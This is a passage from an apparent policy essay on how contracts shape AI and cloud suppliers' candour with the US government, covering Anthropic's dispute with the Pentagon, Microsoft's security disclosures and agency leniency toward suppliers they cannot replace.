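Anthropic's behaviour after February suggests that contracts are not essential to cooperation. It briefed officials from several agencies about Mythos before making the model available outside the company, then gave government partners access and committed resources to national security customers at no charge, while it was suing them. The Pentagon got this help after cancelling its contracts with Anthropic. The company may have hoped to end the dispute, or simply thought the model was too dangerous to release without telling anyone.

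The evidence on whether sellers disclose security flaws is more troubling. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft engineer, told the news organisation ProPublica in 2024 that he had warned the company for years about a flaw in its login software. He recalled a manager saying that acknowledging it could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge federal cloud contract. If Harris is right, the prospect of a contract discouraged Microsoft from disclosing the flaw. Russian hackers later used it in the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft said that protecting customers was its highest priority.

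Security approval didn't guarantee that a seller had been candid. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skill to follow the engineers' work. Microsoft's security plan for the department did not mention China. Within days of the report, the company stopped using engineers in China for defence customers.

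A contract therefore seems to encourage cooperation that makes a supplier look good, such as early briefings and vetting. It is less likely to encourage an admission that could lose the supplier its next contract. A government that wants such admissions has to ask for specific facts, such as where the maintenance staff work, and treat a false answer more harshly than an unwelcome one.

### Are suppliers quiet and agencies lenient?

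The opposite worry is that suppliers keep quiet to protect their sales, while agencies forgive suppliers they can't replace. Amazon and Google have both defied the Pentagon without lasting harm to their business. In 2019 Amazon sued the Pentagon for awarding Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and blamed Trump's hostility for the decision. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021, and Amazon won a place in its successor in 2022. Google refused to renew a contract for analysing drone footage in 2018 after its staff protested, and it also won a place in the 2022 cloud contract.

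A lab reading those cases in 2025 would have expected, at worst, to lose a contract. The Anthropic ban has changed that, and the industry shows signs of caution. In the D.C. case, much of the industry spoke through trade associations, as in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). But Microsoft supported Anthropic under its own name in California. It is too early to tell whether other suppliers have become less willing to object in private, where that would matter most.

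Agencies seem lenient towards suppliers they need. Microsoft kept its place in the joint cloud contract after the review board's damning report on the 2023 breach. Hegseth was also more lenient with Microsoft than with Anthropic, so a change of administration doesn't explain the difference in their treatment. When Microsoft's use of China-based engineers came to light, he complained of a "breach of trust", sent the company a letter of concern and ordered an outside audit. Six months later he banned Anthropic, which had never breached its contract, for refusing to change its terms.

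The Pentagon can't remove Microsoft from its offices in six months, but it had other labs ready to replace Claude. The government became more accommodating once Anthropic had Mythos, which nobody else could supply. If agencies are more lenient with suppliers they can't easily replace, NSPM-11's policy of buying from several labs will make them less lenient. That is good when a supplier has been careless, but it also makes it easier to punish one for disagreeing.

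The Pentagon's rules offer a partial remedy by requiring the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under Section 3252. In this case, Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic. An official who had not spent three months bargaining with the company might have reached the same conclusion, but other suppliers would have had more reason to believe it.
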